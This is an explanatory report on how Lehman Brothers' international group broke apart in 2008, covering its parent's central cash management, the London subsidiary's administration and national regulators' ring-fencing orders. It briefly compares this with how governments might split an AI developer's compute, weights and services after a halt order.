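# Lehman Brothers' cross-border collapse, and what it suggests about governments dividing an AI developer's assets

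## How Lehman Brothers was organised and how it failed

Lehman Brothers was an American investment bank, a firm that trades securities, raises money for companies, and holds and finances investments for hedge funds and other professional clients. It was the fourth largest in the United States, with $639 billion in assets and close to 30,000 staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Lehman Brothers and IndyMac* (2009). Early on Monday, 15 September 2008, its parent company filed for bankruptcy in New York, the largest bankruptcy in American history. Insolvency officials in at least eleven jurisdictions, from Bermuda to Japan, took charge of parts of the firm.

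### One business, thousands of companies

Lehman's managers ran it by line of business, across borders, without much regard to which company employed whom or owned what. Legally, however, it was a group of separate companies, each with its own assets and debts and each subject to the law of the country that had chartered it. The *Report and Recommendations of the Cross-border Bank Resolution Group* (2010), from the Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, puts the number at 2,985 companies in some 50 countries. *The Challenge of Resolving Cross-Border Financial Institutions* (2014), by the finance professor Richard Herring, gives 7,000 in 50 countries. The difference, which does not affect the analysis here, may come from how each count treats shell companies and investment vehicles.

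Lehman chose this structure to get the best return it could while complying with regulatory and tax rules everywhere it worked. The Basel Committee notes that structures this complex are common in large international financial firms. As a side effect, the group's lines of business did not match its legal companies. A trade carried out by one Lehman company could end up on the books of another, and Herring adds that the client did not necessarily know. Someone who thought he was a customer of "Lehman" could turn out to be a creditor of a particular company in a particular country, neither of which he had chosen.

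Three of these companies matter most. Lehman Brothers Holdings Inc. (LBHI), a Delaware company with its head office in New York, was the parent. It owned the rest of the group and managed the group's cash. Lehman Brothers Inc. (LBI) was the American broker-dealer, a firm licensed to trade securities for customers and on its own account. Lehman Brothers International (Europe), or LBIE, was the broker-dealer in London, Lehman's biggest centre outside the United States.

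LBI and LBIE were subsidiaries, which are separate companies owned by another company. A subsidiary's creditors have a claim on its assets, but generally not on its parent's unless the parent has given a guarantee. A branch is a foreign office that is legally part of the same company as the head office. The distinction gets little attention while a group is healthy, but once the group fails, it largely determines which country's court takes charge of what.

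### Who was watching the whole

An international firm's home authority is the regulator in the country where its parent company is based. Its host authorities are the regulators in other countries where it has subsidiaries or branches. Lehman's home authority was the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator. Its host authority in London was the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised both banks and securities firms.

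The SEC had clear statutory power over LBI but none over LBHI. Naked Capitalism's *Lehman* (2010) quotes the bankruptcy court examiner's finding that a 1999 act had left a "void", with no agency in charge of the parent companies of large investment banks. The SEC supervised LBHI anyway under a voluntary scheme, the Consolidated Supervised Entities programme, in which LBHI agreed to let the SEC monitor the whole group and to hold capital according to an international formula.

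According to Herring, the big American investment banks volunteered for supervision by the SEC because the European Union had threatened to make them set up European holding companies unless a competent authority supervised them as groups. The SEC had never done this before, but it persuaded the Europeans that it qualified. Five firms joined, found that the new formula left them with spare capital, and quickly doubled their leverage, the amount of borrowed money for each dollar of their own.

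The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the arm of the US central bank that deals with Wall Street, did not supervise Lehman. Its general counsel, Thomas Baxter (2010), testified in *Too Big to Fail* that it kept two monitors inside Lehman from March 2008, but only because it might lend to the firm and wanted to know its borrower. By September, Lehman had a voluntary supervisor and a potential lender monitoring it, but no US authority could take over the group and run it.

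### What the law offers when such a firm fails

A company is insolvent if it owes more than it owns, or if it cannot pay its debts as they fall due. A firm can pass the first test and fail the second if it cannot sell its assets quickly enough. It was hard to tell whether Lehman passed the first test. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official American inquiry, later recounted that experts from the country's biggest banks met to consider the firm's fate on the afternoon of 12 September, three days before the filing, and could not agree on whether it was solvent.

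Ordinary insolvency law deals with companies one at a time. Under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, the existing managers stay in control, under a judge's supervision, while they reorganise the company or sell it off. In the British procedure of administration, court-appointed administrators, usually accountants, take control from the managers. American broker-dealers cannot use Chapter 11. Instead, a trustee takes charge of them under a separate statute, the Securities Investor Protection Act, which is meant to return customers' property.

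The alternative to all of these is resolution, in which a public authority manages a financial firm's failure itself and tries to keep the useful parts running. This had worked in the United States two months before Lehman failed. On Friday, 11 July 2008, regulators closed IndyMac, a Californian savings bank with more than $30 billion in assets. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation moved most of the assets and the insured deposits into a newly chartered bank over the weekend, and on Monday customers could use virtually all the old services. But those powers covered only banks with insured deposits. The Basel Committee notes that no single American agency could have resolved all the significant companies in the Lehman group.

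Countries also differ in how they handle a failed company with property abroad. Under the universal approach, one court or authority, normally where the company has its head office, gathers the company's assets worldwide and pays creditors in order of priority, wherever they live. Under the territorial approach, each country opens its own proceeding over the assets within its borders. This usually goes with ring-fencing, in which a national authority keeps a multinational firm's local assets in the country for local claimants. An authority can also ring-fence while a firm is healthy, for instance by requiring a foreign bank's branch to hold a minimum amount of assets locally, or by limiting what a subsidiary may send to its parent.

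Since 2001, European Union law has applied the universal approach to banks based in its member states, so only the home country may open proceedings and the others must recognise them. The United States supplied the best-known example of the opposite approach. When the Bank of Credit and Commerce International, chartered in Luxembourg, collapsed in 1991, New York State's regulators treated its New York branch as a separate bank. They pursued assets around the world to pay that branch's creditors before anything went to Luxembourg. American regulators did this openly, but Herring observes that a number of countries that professed the universal approach also ring-fenced the assets they could reach.

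The Basel Committee's members could not agree on which approach was better. The choice would have had a limited effect on Lehman, because both approaches deal with a single company that has branches or property abroad. Under either approach, a subsidiary gets its own local proceeding. Even if every country had been sincerely universalist, LBIE would still have gone to an English court and LBI to an American one. Much of the split came from Lehman's division into separately registered companies, which existed before any regulator made a decision.

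### 9 to 15 September 2008

The main precedent was Bear Stearns, a smaller investment bank that had run out of cash in March 2008. JPMorgan Chase bought it with the help of a $29 billion loan from the New York Fed, and guaranteed its trading obligations until the merger closed. Lehman then had six months to find a buyer or new capital. In June it reported a loss of $2.8 billion, its first since going public.

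On Tuesday, 9 September, the Korea Development Bank announced that it had ended talks about investing in Lehman, and Lehman's shares fell 45%, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Chronology of Selected Events Related to Lehman Brothers* (2010). Figures that circulated inside the Federal Reserve that day showed that Lehman had over 1.3 million derivatives deals and $182 billion of short-term borrowing against securities, compared with $50 billion to $80 billion of such borrowing at Bear Stearns. On Wednesday Lehman announced another quarterly loss, of $3.9 billion. Baxter testified that by Thursday it was apparent to the New York Fed that Lehman would not be able to pay its debts as they came due.

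On Friday evening Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson and the New York Fed's president, Timothy Geithner, gathered the heads of the big Wall Street firms. The court examiner's report, *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010), gives the most detailed account of that weekend. Paulson told the bankers, "Not one penny will come from the Government." They were to finance the assets that no buyer wanted, as another group of banks had done for the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998, or, if they could not, plan for a bankruptcy on Monday. Of the two possible buyers, Bank of America wanted the government to take around $65 billion of assets off Lehman's books. Paulson refused, and Bank of America bought Merrill Lynch instead, which left Barclays, a British bank, as the only possible buyer.

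By Sunday morning Barclays' competitors had agreed to put up money for Lehman's bad assets, so funding for them was no longer the obstacle. Paulson remembered the amount as at least $20 billion, Baxter remembered about $30 billion, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported about $50 billion. The structure of the financing was never final.

Barclays' deal to buy Lehman failed over a guarantee of Lehman's trades. Barclays could sign a merger agreement on Sunday, but it would not own Lehman until the merger closed, which had taken more than two months for Bear Stearns. Until then, Lehman's trading partners would keep dealing with it only if a financially sound firm promised to honour its trades. The New York Fed wanted Barclays to make that promise, as JPMorgan had for Bear Stearns. British rules required Barclays to hold a shareholder vote first, which would take at least days, and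 Asian markets were about to open. The FSA would not waive the vote. According to CNN Money (2008), Paulson told Lehman's president at around 9:45 on Sunday morning in New York that the deal was off because the FSA had turned it down.

American officials have blamed London ever since. Baxter told Valukas that the British government did not want Barclays to buy Lehman. The FSA would not let its decision-makers be interviewed. It replied in writing that Barclays was one of the UK's clearing banks, and that a risk large enough to weaken it could spread through the British financial system. The FSA's chairman also said that there was no precedent for such a waiver. Alistair Darling, the British finance minister, said that the rule was a matter for the FSA and that he would not expose British taxpayers to an American bank's risks, as Channel 4 News' *How Britain could have saved Lehman Brothers*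 reports. The Taipei Times (2009) reports that the British were prepared to accept a bid only with a large guarantee from the private sector or the US Treasury.

The deal faced two separate problems, which Valukas distinguishes in a footnote. The British would not waive the vote, and nobody, including Barclays, had provided a guarantee. A waiver would have allowed Barclays' board to give one, but would not have made the board willing to. By the FSA's account, Barclays had already said on Saturday evening that a structure its board could accept was unlikely. It seems clear that each government wanted the other country to bear the risk. The FSA was also acting more as Barclays' home authority, with the British banking system to protect, than as LBIE's host authority.

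Baxter says that the New York Fed had no legal power to give an unsecured, unlimited guarantee itself. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, testified that saving Lehman would have meant breaking the law. Money and Banking's *Financial Crisis* (2018) contrasts his testimony with a 2018 book by the economist Laurence Ball, who argues that Lehman had ample collateral for a loan that would have averted the sudden bankruptcy. The dispute over whether Lehman had to fail that Monday is separate from the question of how the firm broke up afterwards.

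On Sunday evening Baxter and the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, telephoned Lehman's board. According to the minutes, they said that the board had to decide quickly and that the decision was the board's alone. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, however, states in its chronology that the government directed Lehman to file. LBHI filed under Chapter 11 at 1:45 on Monday morning. Under the American authorities' contingency plan, LBI did not file but stayed open on credit from the New York Fed so that it could wind down its trades. LBIE, which had relied on LBHI for its cash, went into administration in London the same day.

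### Why compare this with an AI developer

An AI developer can be organised in a similar way, operating as one business but with subsidiaries, machines and customers under several governments. One of those governments might issue a halt order, a legally binding instruction to stop training, running or supplying a model. The order would bind whoever that government could reach. Other countries might still have compute, the chips and data centres on which models are trained and run. Some might hold a copy of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with suitable computers can run. Many would have hospitals, firms or ministries that use the service every day. Each government would probably then look first to what lay within its own reach, as national authorities did with Lehman, though this is an inference from one industry to another. The comparison is imperfect,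 since Lehman stopped because it had run out of money, whereas a halted developer might be solvent, and a government that holds a copy of the weights does not deprive anyone else of theirs.

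## What the subsidiaries lost when the parent stopped paying

LBIE's last audited accounts, for the year to November 2007, showed more than $450 billion of assets and a pre-tax profit of more than $1.4 billion. On the morning of 15 September 2008, it had no cash to pay its staff. Lehman had centralised the group's money and shared its computing and record-keeping across borders, so a subsidiary could report large assets and still be unable to operate for a day by itself.

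### How the cash moved

LBHI acted as what Valukas calls the group's central banker. Lehman's treasury staff watched the group companies' balances through the day. They wired cash a company didn't immediately need to an LBHI account, and wired money back when a company ran short. Staff made these transfers by hand as needed, whereas many firms run such cash sweeps automatically every night.

A company got an IOU from LBHI in exchange for its cash. Suppose a borrower repaid $100 on a loan from Lehman Commercial Paper Inc., an American affiliate. The money went into LBHI's bank account. LBHI's books then showed $100 more in cash and a $100 debt to the affiliate, while on the affiliate's books a $100 claim on LBHI replaced the claim on the borrower. An internal ledger recorded each company's share, but the bank account held all their money together. While LBHI was sound, its IOU was as good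 as cash, and the group needed fewer bank accounts and left less money idle. Once LBHI filed for bankruptcy, the affiliate had to pursue its claim in a New York court.

Accounts differ on how this worked for regulated subsidiaries such as LBIE. Valukas, relying on LBHI's own court filing, reports that LBHI funded these companies' obligations in advance and they repaid it from time to time, rather than staff moving cash between them every day. Steven Pearson, one of LBIE's administrators, told the English High Court in his *Witness Statement of Steven Anthony Pearson* (2008) that LBIE had no control over bank accounts, and that LBHI sent the group's companies the cash they needed during each trading day. Both descriptions could be true if LBHI's advances only ever covered a short period. Either way, LBIE could not meet its obligations on Monday unless LBHI paid.

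### From Saturday night to Monday morning

LBIE's directors first contacted partners at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) late on Saturday, 13 September, and met them on Sunday afternoon, when Lehman's management still expected to find a buyer. The partners had less than a day to study the company, whereas prospective administrators of a large company often have several weeks.

The directors knew that LBIE had payments due on Monday that LBHI would have to make. On Sunday they asked LBHI for assurances that it would make them, according to PwC's *Joint Administrators’ Proposals for Achieving the Purpose of Administration* (2008), a report to LBIE's creditors. They also planned what to do if LBHI could not give any. Early that evening they heard that Barclays had pulled out, though the Federal Reserve might still provide emergency lending.

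At about 12:30 am London time, still Sunday evening in New York, LBHI told LBIE that it would no longer make payments to or for LBIE and other Lehman companies, and that it was preparing to file for bankruptcy. Pearson puts this at 11 pm, based on information from the administrators' lawyers. Either way, LBIE's directors had at least six hours' warning, because LBHI did not file until 6:45 am London time. But it was the middle of the night, and LBIE had no other source of cash.

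They spent those hours preparing for court. The boards of LBIE and three other British Lehman companies resolved to put the companies into administration, and Mr Justice Henderson made the orders at 7:56 am. The FSA was represented at the hearing.

Herring attributes the subsidiaries' sudden lack of cash to timing, because LBHI filed before sending the money back out. That is true, but LBHI could not have sent the money later on Monday either. Valukas found that banks including Citibank and JPMorgan froze LBHI's accounts just before the filing, and that Lehman did not regain access until 19 September. The banks kept accepting payments into the frozen accounts, so some money that other firms owed to LBIE ended up with LBHI.

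A small currency trade that Valukas examined shows how many companies one payment could involve. LBIE had agreed to give dollars to an American affiliate in exchange for Norwegian kroner. The affiliate had no foreign-currency accounts, so on 15 September LBI paid about 7 million kroner, or $1.2 million, on its behalf. LBHI's British branch was collecting the money for LBIE and received it in an account at a Norwegian bank. As far as Valukas could establish, LBIE never sent the dollars. The Norwegian bank then asked to keep the kroner to offset a debt, and the New York bankruptcy court refused.

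### The $8 billion

A simpler explanation for LBIE's empty accounts, which emerged within days, was that the parent in New York had taken the money. domain-b's *Lehman UK files $8-billion recovery suit against US parent* (2008) described an 83-page motion in which the administrators demanded the return of $8 billion sent to New York just before the collapse. The explanation was still being repeated a year later, when Marketplace's *Lehman’s Europe wing demands $100B* (2009) added that the transfer had left British staff unpaid.

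In his evidence to the High Court, three weeks after the failure, Pearson was more careful. He said the administrators had written to both LBHI and LBI about "apparent transfers" of some $8.2 billion before the administrations began. He gave no dates for the transfers, did not say which of the British companies had sent the money, and did not allege that anyone had acted improperly. He also contradicted the claim about the staff. In the first two days, the administrators arranged a loan from Carval Investors, an investment firm, so that employees would get their September pay, and they had repaid it by early October.

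There are two innocent explanations for the transfers. The BBC's Joe Lynam said at the time, in a report that News Sniffer has preserved, that London frequently sent money to New York, where it usually earned interest overnight before coming back. In that case, the cash just happened to be in New York when Lehman went bankrupt. LBIE may also have been repaying advances from LBHI, as regulated subsidiaries did periodically. Both explanations are inferences about this particular sum. Lehman may instead have deliberately drained cash from London, but the size of the transfers is poor evidence of that because the group routinely moved billions between its companies.

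Even with the $8 billion, LBIE would probably have failed. PwC estimates that LBIE had borrowed about $104 billion against securities from other firms in the market, and lent out about $109 billion in the same way. LBIE had borrowed a further $92 billion from other Lehman companies and lent them $114 billion. It also relied on guarantees from the American side of the group, which would have been worth little after LBHI filed for bankruptcy. Its trading partners would have had good reason to stop dealing with it even if the cash had come back on Monday morning.

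At the end of August, LBIE's balance sheet showed about $2.8 billion of its own money, excluding client money, in accounts around the world. But in many countries the cash was held as collateral or as deposits with exchanges, so LBIE could not draw on it at once. By 22 October the administrators had recovered $1.3 billion, thirteen times what they had needed to borrow in September, from exchanges and clearing houses, which stand behind trades and make sure both sides complete them.

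### Five more days for LBI

LBI had the same parent, but the New York Fed lent to it until Friday, 19 September, which gave Lehman time to sell most of LBI's business. On Wednesday, lawyers asked the bankruptcy court in New York to approve a sale to Barclays, which wanted Lehman's American operations without the rest of the group. The court heard the case on Friday and approved the sale, and a trustee took over what remained of LBI. SIPC, the American body that protects the customers of failed brokers, reports (2009) that over 135,000 customer accounts, with an estimated $140 billion of property, moved to Barclays and the asset manager Neuberger Berman before the customers had filed claims.

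LBIE's administrators spent the same week looking for money. American law lets a bankrupt company take out new loans that rank ahead of its old debts, but Herring notes that British law had no equivalent, and that the administrators struggled to pay for even the staff cafeteria. They borrowed $100 million, most of which went on wages. LBIE's existing banking arrangements had all stopped working. A commercial bank might have kept any new deposits to cover what Lehman owed it, so the administrators went to the Bank of England, and within three weeks had opened or were opening more than sixty accounts there. The Bank of England did not, however, finance LBIE as the New York Fed had financed LBI.

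LBI was able to complete its outstanding trades, while about 140,000 of LBIE's failed. Of these, some 82,500 were in Europe, 45,000 in Asia and 12,500 in the United States. Accountancy Age's *PwC readies report on Lehman wind-down* quotes the administrator Anthony Lomas as saying that similar help from the British authorities would have made the start of the job "an awful lot easier", and reports that the administrators' work was costing £4 million a week. LBIE's customers waited much longer for their securities than LBI's did.

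The Fed's lending kept LBI's services going for its customers, but LBI's ordinary creditors still recovered less than LBIE's. LBI's unsecured creditors received about 40% of what they claimed, according to IFR's *How Lehman was carved up, and hedge funds won big*. LBIE's had received 100 pence in the pound by 2014, according to PwC's *Lehman Brothers International (Europe) (in administration)*, partly because of a settlement with LBI from which LBIE expected about $9.1 billion. But many of LBIE's original creditors missed the full payout because they had sold their claims to hedge funds. One of the administrators told IFR that only about 10% of LBIE's creditors were original ones who had kept their claims.

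The full payout suggests that LBIE failed for lack of cash and may well have owned more than it owed. It does not prove this, because the administrators had years to recover and sell assets, at prices nobody could have got in September 2008.

### Systems, data and staff

Even with enough cash, LBIE could not have run its business alone. Lehman had over 2,600 software applications, many of them outdated and poorly documented, and they depended heavily on one another. The British businesses used more than 2,000 applications, some of which ran in London and some in New York. About 7,000 servers were in Britain, but PwC found that the systems were not divided by country. London staff used systems that were hosted and run in New York and supported by development teams in India and Sweden. Even the system that controlled entry to LBIE's 31-floor headquarters in London ran from the United States.

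A Lehman service centre in Powai, a suburb of Mumbai, did some of the daily processing of LBIE's trades. To work out LBIE's financial position, the administrators needed help from overseas Lehman staff who were not employed by LBIE or any other company the administrators controlled.

Most of the staff in London were employed by Lehman Brothers Limited and were on long-term secondment to LBIE. Lehman Brothers Limited was a sister company that employed most of the group's people in Europe and also provided its premises and support services. LBI employed some of the expatriates. The court had put Lehman Brothers Limited into administration at the same hearing as LBIE, under the same administrators, which helped. If another country's court had taken charge of it, LBIE might have had to negotiate for nearly its whole workforce. Even so, rival firms were making offers to key staff, and the administrators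 had to pay some of those staff to stay.

The records went out of date almost immediately. LBIE's books had not been reliably updated since 11 September, and its staff had not revalued its derivatives since the 12th. The systems depended on people entering data, such as the market prices that traders typed in, and many of those people stopped after the insolvency. Information about a single hedge fund's positions could be spread over eight systems. The administrators sometimes could not secure LBIE's data because LBHI controlled the system in New York.

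The sale to Barclays made this harder. LBIE's administrators hired American lawyers at very short notice and raised concerns about computer systems and intellectual property at the hearing on 19 September, but the judge approved the sale anyway. Barclays got most of the trading, valuation and accounting systems. Herring adds that Barclays then put its own confidential data into some of them, which gave it a reason to keep others out. Many of Lehman's foreign companies had trouble working out what was on their own balance sheets, though they eventually negotiated access to some of the essential information.

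Several Lehman companies claimed to own intellectual property that LBIE also claimed. The companies had shared the systems for years without needing to settle who owned what. PwC reported in October that neither LBIE nor LBHI fully controlled the platform on which both still depended. The administrators had to negotiate service agreements with Barclays, LBHI and others. Regulators have since asked large banks to prepare arrangements of this kind in advance.

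The administrators also sold part of LBIE. On 23 September they announced a deal with Nomura, a Japanese bank, for Lehman's equities and investment banking business in Europe and the Middle East. About 2,400 staff moved to Nomura, so they kept their jobs and LBIE no longer had to pay them. LBIE still needed some of them to wind down its old trades, so the contract required Nomura to provide services to the administrators. According to Herring, Nomura also received the technology for prime brokerage, the package of services that Lehman sold to hedge funds, by mistake, although Barclays had bought the American part of that business.

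### What LBIE could not do alone

LBIE had its own licence from the FSA and was a member of some 50 exchanges and clearing systems, but many suspended it as soon as it went into administration. This was dangerous because LBIE held large amounts of shares and other securities to offset the risks of its derivatives. When thousands of trading partners cancelled their derivatives, LBIE was left holding the securities in a falling and very volatile market and could not sell most of them itself. On 18 and 19 September the administrators signed agreements with outside brokers to trade on its behalf, and this trading had removed about $5 billion of risk by early October.

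The following table draws on PwC and Pearson.

| What LBIE needed | Where it came from before the failure | What the administrators used instead |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for each day's payments | LBHI | A $100 million loan, then recovered deposits |
| Bank accounts for its own money | Accounts at LBHI level | New accounts at the Bank of England |
| Access to markets | LBIE's own memberships | Outside brokers |
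| Staff | Mostly Lehman Brothers Limited | Retained staff, plus services from Nomura |
| Computer systems | A platform shared with the whole group | Service agreements with Barclays, Nomura and LBHI |
| Up-to-date records | Shared systems, with support from India and New York | Manual checking against outside firms' records |

Only the market memberships belonged to LBIE, and they were of little use once the exchanges suspended it. LBIE needed cash within hours and a way to trade within days, but it could manage with poor records for longer, at a growing cost. Replacing the shared systems took years. In 2011 the administrators reduced their reliance on other firms' computer services, which PwC says saved over $200 million a year.

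## What national regulators ordered in the first days

At 7 am London time on Monday, 15 September 2008, fifteen minutes after LBHI filed for bankruptcy, Japan's financial regulator ordered Lehman's Tokyo broker to keep assets in the country. The English court put LBIE into administration 56 minutes later. Within a few days, authorities in Germany, Australia, Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea had also restricted Lehman companies. An American regulator had already done so on Sunday.

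The authorities used four different measures. An order to keep assets in the country stops money from leaving, but the company can otherwise carry on. A stop on payments temporarily prevents the company from paying its creditors, wherever they live. A business suspension bars new trades, usually with exceptions so that the firm can finish old ones. Insolvency proceedings put a court in charge of the company and, eventually, of who gets paid. Only an order to keep assets in the country is ring-fencing by design, though a stop on payments also keeps money at home while it lasts.

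### Sunday and Monday

In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued an order to Lehman Brothers Commercial Bank in Salt Lake City, which held insured deposits. Under the *Order to Cease and Desist* (2008), dated 14 September, the bank could not, without written permission, lend to LBHI or any other Lehman company, do most other kinds of business with them, or pay dividends. It had to request permission at least 15 days in advance, which amounted to a refusal that weekend. The bank had agreed to the order, which still let it pay other Lehman companies for services under existing contracts, including computer systems and shared staff. The FDIC therefore cut off the parent's access to the bank's money while letting the bank keep using the group's systems.

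Japan's Financial Services Agency went further in its first order. According to *Administrative Actions on Lehman Brothers Japan Inc* (2008), it told the company to keep assets in Japan equal to all its liabilities except those owed overseas. For example, if the company owed $10 billion, including $6 billion overseas, it had to keep $4 billion in Japan. The agency said it feared money would flow out to Lehman companies abroad, at the expense of creditors and investors. It also told the company to determine exactly what each customer had deposited and not to use up its property unreasonably.

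The agency then asked the company about its finances. The company replied that it was concerned about its ability to pay in the longer run because LBHI had filed. At 1:30 pm London time, 9:30 pm in Tokyo, the agency suspended the company's business until 26 September. According to *Administrative Actions on Lehman Brothers Japan Inc. (2)* (2008), the company could still complete contracts from before 12 September and return customers' assets. The next morning it applied for civil rehabilitation, a Japanese court procedure for reorganising an insolvent company. In *Press Conference by Toshimitsu Motegi, Minister for Financial Services* (2008), the minister told a reporter that this did not call for a new order, because the agency had suspended the company "in anticipation of that move".

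In Germany, the financial supervisor BaFin (2008) imposed a moratorium on Lehman Brothers Bankhaus, a Frankfurt bank with a balance sheet of about €16.2 billion and branches in London, Milan and Seoul. The bank could not make payments or dispose of assets, and could accept only payments of debts owed to it. BaFin did not say what time it issued the order, but it cited the British administrations as a reason, and the German government later said that BaFin made the final decision that morning. Together, these suggest a time between about 8 and 11 am in London.

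LBIE's directors applied for administration themselves, and Britain's FSA did not freeze anything. The FSA's statement that day, *Lehman Brothers Holding Inc* (2008), described LBIE as already in administration and promised an orderly wind-down. In response to the administration, the UK Debt Management Office suspended LBIE as a dealer in British government bonds (*Suspension of GEMM Status*, 2008), and the London Stock Exchange declared it a defaulter (*Lehman Brothers International (Europe) Declaration of Default*, 2008).

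LBIE's Dubai branch also closed, but the local regulator stressed that it had not ordered the closure. In Gulf News' *DFSA clarifies issue with Lehman Brothers*, the Dubai Financial Services Authority says that LBIE had not breached its requirements and that the closure was "the legal consequence of administration proceedings" in Britain. Because the branch was part of LBIE, the English administrators controlled it and would decide whether it could do any business. This is the universal approach in practice, but the result for customers was the same as if Dubai had closed the branch itself.

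In Australia, private firms acted first. Lehman's broker there relied on Citi Securities Clearing Australia and Berndale Securities to settle its trades, and both ended their services on Monday. ASX's *Lehman Brothers Australia* (2008) explains that the stock exchange suspended the broker only because no one was left to clear its trades.

Switzerland was slower to act. On Monday a spokesman for its banking regulator assured reporters that Swiss banks were well capitalised, according to Trade Arabia's *Swiss banks 'well capitalised'* (2008). The bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers Finance AG, a Zurich company, began only on 22 December, as FINMA's *Lehman Brothers Finance AG in Liquidation* records.

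### Tuesday and after

*Japan Banks Loan Exposure to Lehman* (2008) reports that markets in Hong Kong and South Korea were closed on Monday for a holiday. This may be why their regulators acted a day later, but it is not a complete explanation, because Monday was also a holiday in Japan and the senior officials of Japan's agency all worked through it.

On Tuesday Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission issued "restriction notices" limiting the transactions of four Lehman companies. According to a cable to Washington, the U.S. Consulate Hong Kong's *Lehman Trading Operations Suspended in Hong Kong* (2008), the notices were meant to preserve the companies' assets and protect their clients and the investing public. The stock exchange suspended Lehman's main broker there the same day, and the clearing house declared it in default, according to HKEX's *Lehman Brothers Securities Asia Limited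 Declared a Defaulter* (2008). The futures broker, also under a restriction notice, kept its market access until trading ended on Wednesday. By Thursday both brokers had provisional liquidators from the accounting firm KPMG, as Kwong (2008) reports in *Liquidators for investment bank's HK units appointed*.

Singapore's restrictions were milder and came in stages. On Monday the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the central bank and financial regulator, said only that it was monitoring events. On Tuesday the Singapore Exchange barred the local Lehman company from taking new positions and began moving its customers' derivatives to other brokers (SGX, 2008). The central bank then required the company to get permission before paying third parties, according to Gulf News' *Lehman unit needs approval for payments*.

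South Korea's Financial Services Commission suspended some operations of Lehman's Seoul units. It said it aimed to protect local investors and ensure that foreign exchange and derivatives contracts were carried out, according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives.

The table lists the main orders in London time.

| When | Authority and company | Power or instrument | What it ordered | Stated reason |
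|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday 14 September | FDIC: Lehman Brothers Commercial Bank | Federal Deposit Insurance Act, section 8(b)(1) | No lending to other Lehman companies, no dividends | LBHI's worsening finances |
| Monday, 7 am | Japan's Financial Services Agency: Lehman Brothers Japan | Financial Instruments and Exchange Act, articles 51 and 56-3 | Keep assets in Japan to cover local liabilities | Money might flow to affiliates abroad |
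| Monday, about 8 to 11 am | BaFin: Lehman Brothers Bankhaus | Moratorium | Stop payments and disposals | Secure the remaining assets |
| Monday, 1:30 pm | Japan's Financial Services Agency: Lehman Brothers Japan | Same act, article 52(1)(vii) | Suspend business until 26 September | Doubts about ability to pay |
| Monday | Australian Securities Exchange: Lehman Brothers Australia | Operating rules | Suspend from the market | No clearing firm |
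| Tuesday, by 12:15 pm | Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission: four companies | Restriction notices | Limit transactions | Preserve assets, protect clients and investors |
| Tuesday | Singapore Exchange: Lehman Brothers Pte | Suspension by the exchange | No new positions | Orderly markets |
| About Tuesday | South Korea's Financial Services Commission: Seoul units | Partial suspension | Stop some operations | Protect local investors, see contracts carried out |

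### What the regulators had heard from Washington

On Monday the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, said his agency had worked closely "for several days" with Britain's FSA, Germany's BaFin and Japan's Financial Services Agency (Langton 2008, *Lehman files for bankruptcy*). He also mentioned counterparts in other markets without naming them.

The German government gave parliament a rather different account. Opposition members had asked when ministers first learned that Lehman might file, that it probably would, and that it had. The government's reply, published as the Bundestag's *Bedeutung des Moratoriums gegenüber der Lehman Brothers Bankhaus Aktiengesellschaft für den Finanzplatz* (2008), did not mention any call from Washington. The government said that Lehman's difficulties had been public knowledge for some time, and that it had learned of the latest events from two SEC press releases,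 at the same time as everyone else. The earlier one, the SEC's *Statement Regarding Recent Market Events and Lehman Brothers* (2008), came out on Sunday evening in Washington, when it was already Monday in Berlin. In it, the SEC said that American officials were working with Lehman on "the issues that it faces", but mainly tried to reassure LBI's customers.

But the same reply shows that German officials were preparing before either press release. On 14 September BaFin asked the Frankfurt bank's managers whether it could survive without its parent, and they said it did not have the cash. The finance ministry also knew before LBHI filed that a filing would force BaFin to impose a moratorium. Cox and the German government could both be right, if the SEC was talking to BaFin while ministers waited for the news. BaFin could equally have been reacting to that weekend's heavy press coverage of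 Lehman.

Japan's FSA must also have prepared in advance, since it is hard to believe that anyone drafted the asset order in the fifteen minutes after LBHI filed. It is unclear how much the Americans had told the agency. When a reporter asked Motegi how his agency had exchanged information with foreign authorities so far, and how it would do so in future, he answered only the second part, saying that it planned to talk to them almost every day. A week later the agency's commissioner said in *Press Conference by FSA Commissioner Takafumi Sato* (2008) that national authorities had cooperated closely over Lehman, but he gave no details.

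The FSA in London knew the most, because it had spent the weekend in the negotiations over Barclays' proposed purchase of Lehman. The Monetary Authority of Singapore may have known much less. On Monday it listed its contacts as banks, the exchange and "relevant financial institutions", but named no foreign regulator. The clearing firms told the Australian exchange that they had stopped clearing for Lehman.

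None of these public statements mentions a regulator warning another about an order before issuing it. Such warnings would have helped LBIE's administrators, for example, because LBIE had lent heavily to other Lehman companies and they needed to know about any order that stopped a Lehman company from sending money abroad. The Basel Committee later concluded that a firm like Lehman has so many home and host authorities, and a crisis moves so fast, that the authorities struggle to keep up with each other's actions.

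### Which orders did damage

None of the foreign orders brought down LBHI or LBIE. By the time Japan's regulator acted, LBHI had told LBIE that it would stop paying. The Basel Committee warns that ring-fencing in one country can put more stress on a group's companies elsewhere and make further defaults more likely. That would have been a serious danger a week earlier, when LBHI was still moving cash around the group, but it had stopped doing so by Monday morning. The FDIC issued its order before the filing, but on a Sunday, when little money could have moved anyway.

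The Australian and British suspensions mostly formalized what had already happened, but they could still do harm, as LBIE's administrators found when they needed to sell its securities. In Australia, the two clearing firms promised to complete the broker's unsettled trades, which limited the harm to the people it had traded with.

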